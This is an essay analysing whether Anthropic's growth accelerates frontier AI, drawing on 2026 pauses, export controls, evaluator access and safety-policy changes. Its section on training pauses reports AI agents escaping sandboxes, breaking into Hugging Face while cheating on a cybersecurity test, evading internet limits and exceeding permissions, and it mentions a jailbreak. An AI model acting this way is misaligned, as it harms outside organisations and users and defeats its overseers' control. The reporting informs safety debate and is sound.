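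The suspension of Fable 5 is the only episode whose timing no laboratory chose. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply (statement quoted in Willison, 2026). Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) attributes the order to a reported jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) from security testing at Amazon. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

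OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was unavailable. OpenAI could have brought the launch forward to win over customers who had lost access to Fable 5, but it could not have trained the model in two weeks. The suspension was also a mild test, because Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. It may have slowed Anthropic's research more than an ordinary release restriction would, since the order also barred the company's foreign employees from using its best models.

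### Training pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back training in the summer of 2026, so neither pause shows what a lab does when its rival stops. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. OpenAI said it had stopped one type of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

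The two companies had similar problems that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Claude models had reached the internet from test environments Anthropic believed were sealed, and had got into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These incidents explain the overlap between the pauses better than one company copying the other. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the first three days of September, so the pauses did not hold up models that were nearly finished.

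OpenAI paused again in late September, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch, says the pause followed a series of incidents. In one, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and used a public chatbot, which exposed users' images. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

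Around the same time, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

Anthropic kept releasing models when OpenAI paused after an incident on 20 September. It launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 within days, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. But it must have trained Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 before the pause, so those launches show Anthropic keeping to its own schedule rather than speeding up to fill a gap. Google also kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan commentary, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

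Anthropic then postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month, according to Tech Trenches, which cites the company's prospectus of 26 October. A company trying to exploit a rival's pause would have started that run as early as it could. In Gan's race model, a laboratory sometimes slows down when a rival does, and OpenAI's pause may have meant that the delay put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage. But Anthropic said it delayed the run to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and it might have done so even if OpenAI had not paused.

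OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra model than if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, which puts it about 2.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI had regained the lead, at least in scientific work, within two months of the pause.

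OpenAI's unreleased models kept improving too. The company tracks them by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). On OpenAI's scale, GPT-4 scored 0.91, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.76 and an unreleased model scored 0.73, according to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026). The score fell more during 2026 than in the previous three years or more combined. The pauses clearly did not stop progress, though the score might have fallen further without them. Outsiders can't check these figures because they come from tests on OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that they miss some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning, 凤凰网 reports.

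### What Anthropic's six-week delay costs

Amodei described the delay to Anthropic's next model as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. However, starting a training run six weeks late need not delay the finished model by six weeks, because the laboratory will have more compute when it starts. If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year, then after 42 days it has

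$$4^{42/365}\approx 1.17$$

times as much. A run that would have taken 90 days then takes 77, and the model is ready 29 days late instead of 42. This is an illustration, since Anthropic has not published the length of the run.

Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay. Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time but certainly not all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and it is moving more than 100 others. If the engineers stay there, this could slow its model development long after the six-week delay ends.

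If Anthropic holds back its next model, the frontier slows only if that model would have led it. If OpenAI or Google reaches the same capability first, Anthropic loses its position but the frontier advances on the same date.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when the run begins, so outsiders can't tell a deliberate delay from a missed deadline. The newsletter still believes that Anthropic rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

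Restricting its own use of its models may slow Anthropic more than withholding releases does. It has put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

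METR's findings allow a rough estimate of what the wait costs. Its staff examined Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company's models were getting better at roughly double their earlier rate, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. They credited Anthropic's own use of AI with about 80% of the gain, Tech Trenches reports. Without that contribution, the pace would fall from 2 times the old rate to 1.2 times. Over 14 days, the lost progress would be

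$$14\times\left(1-\frac{1.2}{2}\right)=5.6\ \text{days}.$$

The real loss is probably smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. The loss will grow if AI takes over more of the research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, which he considers optimistic. Six waits total 84 days, but on the estimate above they would set Anthropic back by at most 34 days. Anthropic also exempts safety and security research from the wait and decides itself which projects qualify.

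### Whether rivals follow Anthropic's example

Anthropic could slow the frontier much more by getting its rivals to hold back too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones.

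Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, bringing in evaluators. Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators on the same terms, which doesn't require a company to slow down. Elon Musk also backed Amodei but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

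Amodei's essay probably influenced the wording and timing of Altman's pledge more than his views. Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and OpenAI had already paused some training in August. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the essay met a friendly audience partly because Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about safety and the summer's hacks had made the danger concrete. Amodei's essay also linked to an open letter by employees on pacing frontier AI development, so pressure from staff may have influenced both companies.

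On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). One company's commitment had become an industry pledge in 17 days, though the pledge was voluntary and vaguer.

Both companies have since given evaluators access, but less than their leaders promised. Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team, but excluded user data, legal matters and the design of its models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can also ask METR to redact information in agreed categories, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture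 as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter objecting to such commercial ties.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, about two months after Altman promised employee-level access. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI decides access based on what each evaluation needs. Zvi concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House document and did not mention his pledge.

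In October, OpenAI also fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed one man's claim that staff were now afraid to speak up.

Evaluators could make an agreement to slow down easier to keep by confirming that a rival had stopped a training run, though they do not slow a laboratory down by themselves. OpenAI complained that it had paused without knowing what others were doing, a problem evaluators might solve.

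OpenAI responded to Amodei's second essay hours after he announced the six-week delay. Its post, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Tech Trenches notes that the post specified no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. OpenAI again agreed with the principle without announcing a delay of its own.

The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would not depend on rivals' goodwill. If METR's estimates for Anthropic held for every laboratory, each would lose at most 24 to 36 days of progress per generation. But President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown. Anthropic had also been promoting a much narrower bill in Congress, according to a Politico report that Tech Trenches describes. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an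 imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

### Whether a smaller Anthropic would have had the same influence

Amodei thinks a company can influence its rivals' safety practices without leading, though leading gives it more influence. His main example is recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This depends on Anthropic's reputation as well as its size, but rivals get this feedback more often when a company hires thousands of people. Zvi worries that some candidates name a practice only to fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

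Rivals also copied Anthropic when it was much smaller. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were also pressing companies for such policies, so Anthropic may deserve only part of the credit. But it set an example without gigawatts of compute, and a smaller Anthropic could probably have prompted a pledge on evaluators in 2026, especially after the Hugging Face attack.

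A company's size matters more in an agreement where each company slows down only if the others do. OpenAI would gain little if a laboratory that didn't threaten it promised to slow down, but a delay at today's Anthropic could protect OpenAI's market position. The two companies have made no such agreement so far. Anthropic's growth also means that one more company would have to take part. In Gan's model, competitors are more likely to speed up when one of them holds back if there are more of them, so Anthropic's growth may also have made a general slowdown harder to reach.

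## What Anthropic, its critics and outside observers claim

Anthropic's chief executive and its critics accept that the company's success speeds up its rivals at least a little. They disagree about how much, and about what would have happened otherwise. The largest published estimates concern the founding of Anthropic or its founders' earlier work at OpenAI, so they are of little use for judging the effect of the company's later growth.

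### Why Anthropic works at the frontier

Anthropic set out its original reasoning in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. It argued that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a laboratory that studied only small models would miss the most important problems. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the same belief inside the company that summer. Anthropic also acknowledged that research meant to make AI safer could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

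This is a good argument for having access to models near the frontier but a weaker one for leading, and it sets no limit on how much compute is enough. Anthropic's leaders may have agreed early on. Several people who spoke to Amodei, including early investors, came away believing that Anthropic would build strong models for research but release them only after a rival had released something as good. Some employees later said that this had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. Claude 3 Opus took the ECI record in early 2024, so any such policy had ended by then.

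Even under that policy, Anthropic could still have affected the pace. A company that always releases second cannot raise the level of the best public model, but it can still win customers, and a rival that expects to be matched within weeks has a reason to hurry.

Anthropic's best reply is that frontier research costs billions of dollars, which only competitive products can earn. But METR's staff studied Anthropic's models in 2026 without training any of their own, so some safety research needs access to a frontier model more than ownership of one, though METR had that access only because Anthropic granted it.

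### The end of the promise to pause alone

Anthropic's earlier safety policy implied that the company would stop training if it could not keep the risks of its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blames a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that promising to pause alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

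This reasoning assumes that frontier AI would keep advancing without Anthropic, so it treats the company as almost fully replaceable. The policy makes an exception if that assumption fails. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic promises to delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

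But the exception would rarely apply. Claude Fable 5 led the public record for 86 days by less than a point, and Amodei says that leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has that evidence.

Under the July version of Anthropic's policy, a model can count as highly capable if AI progress doubles, so that a year brings as much as two years would have before, plausibly because AI is doing the research. METR's central estimate for Anthropic's own models roughly matches this, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the estimate is very uncertain and Anthropic also requires signs that progress will accelerate further. Anthropic updated the policy again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its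 IPO filing to warning investors*.

Critics object that many people had understood the old promise as unconditional. A more important objection for the pace of AI is that by announcing it won't pause alone, a company gives up the chance of a rival joining its pause. The employee who led the rewrite replied that some companies just behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity. The pauses of 2026 partly support this reply. Rivals did not visibly slow down in response, but they did not clearly speed up either.

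In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" AI development if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development*. In November it delayed a training run without waiting for others to slow down or pause.

The policy implies that the frontier would keep its pace if Anthropic stopped, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field. Both can be true if the acceleration is hard to reverse. Google, for example, is unlikely to disband the coding team it set up to catch up with Claude just because Anthropic delays a model. In that case, Anthropic's scale-up did speed up the frontier, but a pause now would undo little of that acceleration.

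### The argument from China

In its May 2026 essay *2028*, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of the Chinese government in AI. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, an end to distillation, and faster adoption of AI by democracies.

None of these policies requires Anthropic to be large. OpenAI and Google would also benefit from them, and the United States would lead in chips even without Claude.

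Anthropic's main example has the same weakness. The company warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws. But without Anthropic, the first such model would probably still have been American, because OpenAI was closer behind Anthropic than the Chinese laboratories were.

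Anthropic argues that close competition from China makes companies hurry. By the same reasoning, close competition between two American companies should make them hurry too. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to each other than either is to its Chinese competitors, so this reasoning implies that Anthropic's rise put more pressure on OpenAI. Anthropic could reply that a large American lead over China would give American companies time to slow down together, but they have not agreed to do so.

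Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls, because they would make it harder for the Chinese developer Moonshot to compete. Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. In it, the company warns that precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. The warning is about lost sales, but it also implies that Anthropic would lose its position by being cautious, without necessarily slowing anyone else.

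The prospectus also shows why Anthropic would find it hard to stop releasing models. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue, Yeni Şafak reports. If Anthropic released nothing for half a year, some customers would stay, but it would be selling old models against newer ones from OpenAI and Google. A smaller Anthropic would face the same market pressure.

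Anthropic told investors that because its models now contribute to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hsu has no obvious stake in the answer, but his remark only addresses what the money is for, and the race might move just as fast without these investors' money.

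Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A warning that something could happen is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects it. The revenue figures deserve more trust, because false ones would expose the company to legal claims.

### An estimate of three to five months

The largest published estimate of Anthropic's own effect comes from an online debate in 2023. A critic guessed that over the previous nine months, Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, or would do so. The argument went roughly like this:

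1. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had released products near the frontier, and Google was not yet a serious competitor.
2. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have spent longer on ChatGPT, and then on GPT-4 without extra features such as plug-ins.
3. OpenAI therefore probably released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have.
4. Each new feature, such as Claude's ability to read 100,000 tokens at once, forced OpenAI to find an answer.
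5. Earlier products attracted money, talent and chips earlier, so the effect would grow.

If nine months of progress would have taken 12 to 14 months without Anthropic, the company made the frontier advance 33% to 56% faster. The $433 million it spent on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 can't explain so large an effect, so nearly all of it would have to come from rivals speeding up in response. By comparison, OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward by at most 20 days, in response to Google.

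The claim about ChatGPT is the weakest step in the argument. Anthropic had no public product in November 2022, so OpenAI would have had to react to what it knew or feared about a private one. That is possible, since Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, but a private product is less likely to have shifted a launch by months than one already taking customers.

A defender of careful frontier laboratories replied that launching a product earlier doesn't bring all later AI forward by the same amount. The defender argued that OpenAI would have continued its research while it held ChatGPT back, that existing laboratories already had enough money to work at close to full speed for the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that GPT-4 would have been just as impressive either way.

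The disagreement depends on what brings investors into AI. If investment grows with the time since the public first noticed AI, launching ChatGPT three months earlier brings later investment forward by about three months. If investment depends on how good the best model is, the launch date hardly affects it as long as GPT-4 arrives on schedule. The defender expected the truth to be somewhere between the two, and added that an earlier ChatGPT also made policymakers pay attention sooner.

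The critic thought the effect could exceed the original delay, because earlier AI would speed up AI research. The defender answered that the launches and demonstrations that attract investment would have happened eventually, so bringing them all forward by three months shouldn't bring the final result forward by more than three months.

The defender had worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, but thought that another careful laboratory did much less harm once ChatGPT had started the rush. If so, scaling up the 2023 estimate in proportion to Anthropic's compute would be a mistake. Neither writer was neutral. The critic favoured public campaigns to slow the laboratories down, and the defender was arguing for a strategy that included building a careful laboratory.

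### The founders and the people they attracted

Another critic calls the researchers who founded Anthropic "moderate accelerationists" and begins with their work at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he argued for making the models larger as fast as possible while delaying their release. Most of Anthropic's founders also worked on a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and compute. GPT-3 then led researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta to ask for more resources for large language models. The critic guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed, and gives Amodei's circle much of the responsibility.

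Even if that is right, it is weak evidence about the scale-up, because those events came before Anthropic existed and would be the same whether or not the company had stayed at its early-2025 size. OpenAI's other leaders also wanted larger models. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, and Alec Radford had started the GPT series, so OpenAI might have taken the same path more slowly without Anthropic's future founders. The critic doubts that anyone can control highly advanced AI, which rules out almost any safety benefit large enough to justify the speed-up. The critic also acknowledges that the essay is not a balanced analysis.

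The talent argument applies more directly to the present. Anthropic gave engineers who worry about AI a frontier laboratory they were willing to join, and 80,000 Hours recommended working there. If Anthropic hired an engineer who would have refused a job at OpenAI, it added an engineer to the frontier laboratories without taking one from a rival.

A rough calculation with invented shares shows how much Anthropic might speed up progress by bringing more researchers into frontier AI. If it employs a fifth of the researchers at the five large American laboratories, and a fifth of its researchers would otherwise have stayed out of the field, the laboratories would have 4% fewer researchers in total without Anthropic. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, it would be 2% slower, or about 15 days behind after two years. If half of Anthropic's researchers would have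 stayed out, the delay would be about 37 days.

The average may also hide the most important cases, because a few exceptional researchers can matter more than hundreds of others. An engineer who avoids frontier laboratories may still contribute to them. Amodei and others developed a way of training AI on human feedback partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into useful products.

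Some people extend the talent argument to money, arguing that without Anthropic's founders, no independent company could have competed with OpenAI, so Amazon would have had no similar company to invest in. Others answer that xAI and Inflection also raised large sums, and that a new company could have hired people from the leading laboratories. This dispute matters a lot for the never-founded case but less for the freeze, in which Anthropic already exists. Investors who cared about safety were important when Anthropic was small, but they can hardly have supplied much of the $141.1 billion it had raised by June 2026.

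Critics add that a laboratory dependent on investors will resist any rule that would slow it down much. They accuse Anthropic of trying to weaken AI safety bills in California and New York. If a larger Anthropic makes strict laws less likely, its growth also speeds up frontier AI through policy. Amodei's autumn 2026 proposal for a compulsory wait between models is evidence against this criticism, though Anthropic was promoting a much narrower bill at the same time.

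### What "race dynamics" can mean

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, many people who worried about AI said the release was bad for "race dynamics". One defender objected that the phrase covered several different mechanisms.

Suppose OpenAI responds by releasing its next model three months earlier. It would have to shorten pretraining, later training, safety testing or product testing. Because it would still need a better model than Claude 3, it would be more likely to cut testing than training. Such a release would be less safe, but it would not mean that OpenAI had learned to build better models any sooner.

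A rival could also move people and chips into its main models. The defender thought that safety researchers would be hard to reassign, because they have different skills and motives, but that OpenAI could take resources from projects such as Sora. Two years later, OpenAI did close Sora and used the freed compute for other models, though only after Anthropic had become a far larger competitor. The defender had doubted that Claude 3 itself would change OpenAI's plans much.

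Finally, rivals can learn from a release. Just knowing that a capability is possible may help researchers guess how to build it. The defender thought OpenAI probably knew everything important in Claude 3 already, and put the worst case at about three months. GPT-4 Turbo passed Claude 3 Opus on the ECI 40 days after Opus came out. That was too soon for OpenAI to have learned much from it, which fits the lower end of the defender's range.

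Another writer concluded that Anthropic speeds up AI "at least a little", because few companies are at the frontier and each one puts some pressure on OpenAI to release sooner. But Anthropic seems to have revealed little about reasoning models before OpenAI and DeepSeek had made the idea public. The writer worried more that other companies and governments may become more adversarial when a company known for caution says it wants a lasting advantage from self-improving AI. That could make the race worse even if the best models arrive on the same date.

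### A world with only OpenAI and Google

In a 2026 debate, a writer who was unsure whether Anthropic had done more good than harm argued that critics compare it with the wrong alternative. Without Anthropic, the writer said, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have led frontier AI development, and there might have been fewer safety tests, less cooperation with the British government's AI Security Institute and less money for safety research. The writer granted that Anthropic had accelerated capabilities but did not think this settled the question.

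In Gan's model, adding a third laboratory shortens the race by almost ten months, but adding a fifth changes nothing. Even if the model is right, Anthropic's effect on the pace of frontier AI could therefore be very large or zero, depending on whether Meta and SpaceXAI count as serious competitors.

The main claims about pace imagine quite different alternatives.

| Claim | What happens instead | Claimed effect of Anthropic on pace |
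|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone | Anthropic stops and others continue | Little or none |
| Amodei's second essay | Anthropic competes without leading | Some speed-up |
| Critic in 2023 | Nobody founds Anthropic | 3–5 months within nine months |
| Defender of Claude 3 | Anthropic holds back one model | Up to 3 months at worst |
| Writer in 2026 | OpenAI and Google lead | Some speed-up, perhaps worth the cost |

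None of them estimates what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed at its early-2025 size, or had bought one gigawatt less.

### Replaceable in capabilities but not in safety

Anthropic's case depends on two assumptions. The first is that OpenAI or Google would have built equally good models at the same time without it, so Anthropic adds little speed. The second is that they would have been much less likely to adopt the same safety practices without it, since otherwise Anthropic would also add little safety.

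Anthropic's success may both spread its safety practices and speed up its rivals' work on AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks only after Anthropic had, and rivals usually passed Claude's records within three months. Rivals pay attention to Anthropic's safety practices partly because it takes their customers and recruits, and those losses also give them a reason to build better models sooner.

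A larger Anthropic could still slow AI on balance if its influence were large enough. Suppose its growth brought the frontier forward by five weeks, and a law requiring a wait between models would delay each of the next six generations by 30 days, or 180 days in total. Anthropic's growth would then have to raise the chance of such a law by about 19 percentage points to cancel the speed-up. These figures are only illustrative, but Anthropic has published nothing showing that its growth has made such a law that much more likely.

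Critics who think that Anthropic greatly accelerates AI but has no influence on safety must explain why rivals respond to its products but not to its safety practices. If Anthropic is important enough to make OpenAI work faster, its example should also be able to make OpenAI more careful, and a pause at Anthropic should relieve some of the pressure on OpenAI to move quickly.

A plausible explanation is that a company loses money immediately when a rival releases a better coding agent, but usually not when a rival adopts a better safety policy. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits this explanation. It moved compute in response to Claude's success with business customers but gave outside evaluators less access than Altman had promised.
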